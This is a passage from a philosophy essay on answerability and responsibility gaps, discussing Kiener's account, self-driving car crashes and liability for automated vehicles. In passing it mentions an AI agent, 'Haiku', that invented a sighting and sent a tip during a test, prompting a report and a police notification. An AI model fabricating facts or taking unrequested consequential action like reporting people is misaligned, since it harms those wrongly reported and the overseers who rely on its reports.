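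As Kiener explains in *AI and Responsibility*, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. She need not be at fault. Williams's lorry driver is answerable because all drivers must guard against hitting people. The family of the child he killed may ask him to explain what happened, acknowledge his part in it and assure them that he took care. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them, which Kiener counts as a further harm. Kiener thinks answering them is part of what Gardner would call the next best thing for the driver to do.

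Kiener then imagines a self-driving car. Carol has designed its software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, since another person's contribution doesn't excuse one's own. The testers, regulators and designers who contributed are answerable too. If Carol had instead built a faulty backup system that never ran, she would not be answerable, because she would have caused nothing.

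We can't question every contributor, and it would be arbitrary to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that people can help by taking responsibility, by which he means letting others hold them answerable, so that nobody is singled out unfairly. The problem is less serious when the contributors work for one company. Anthropic could answer for the tip on behalf of everyone who set up the test, and it published a report and notified the police.

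Answering for an accident requires much less than Ana may owe Ben, because she could explain herself fully without leaving the path. Kiener's condition about prior obligations is more useful for a duty to avert harm. If someone already had to guard against a harm, it would be odd if she could ignore it once it was under way. Like Adams's account, the condition places the duty on the people who took on the risk, and it applies to the AI agent only if the agent itself can have obligations.

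Kiener defines an answerable agent as someone we can intelligibly ask to justify her attitudes and conduct. We could ask Haiku why it sent the tip, and it would probably give a fluent reply. But since Haiku can invent a sighting, it could also invent a motive, so the reply alone wouldn't show its real reason.

Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that this debate maps onto older disputes about reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If responsibility requires someone we could fittingly resent, a faultless accident leaves a responsibility gap whether or not a machine is involved. Nobody should resent Ana for her careful step, but she may still have to go down to the stream. So someone can have a duty to stop the harm even when there is a gap of this kind.

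### Choosing to drive

Steel suggests that once very safe automated cars are cheap, choosing to drive oneself becomes a ground for strict liability. If so, these cars may also change what human drivers owe. Suppose automated cars injured one-fifth as many pedestrians per mile as careful human drivers. A person who drove for pleasure would then impose five times the necessary risk, and Conscientious Driver could no longer excuse an accident like hers as an unavoidable risk of getting about. This is a good reason for her to pay for a pedestrian's broken leg. It might also require her to make a greater sacrifice to prevent the injury, though it would hardly show that she is liable to be killed. Someone who can't afford an automated car, or who lives where none are available, would still have most of the old excuse.

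The automated cars would still injure some people. Their passengers would have chosen the safest way to travel, so it would be hard to justify charging them for the injuries. The company that runs the cars could pay instead and add the cost to its fares, like the company that sells guided walks, even though the car would owe nothing.
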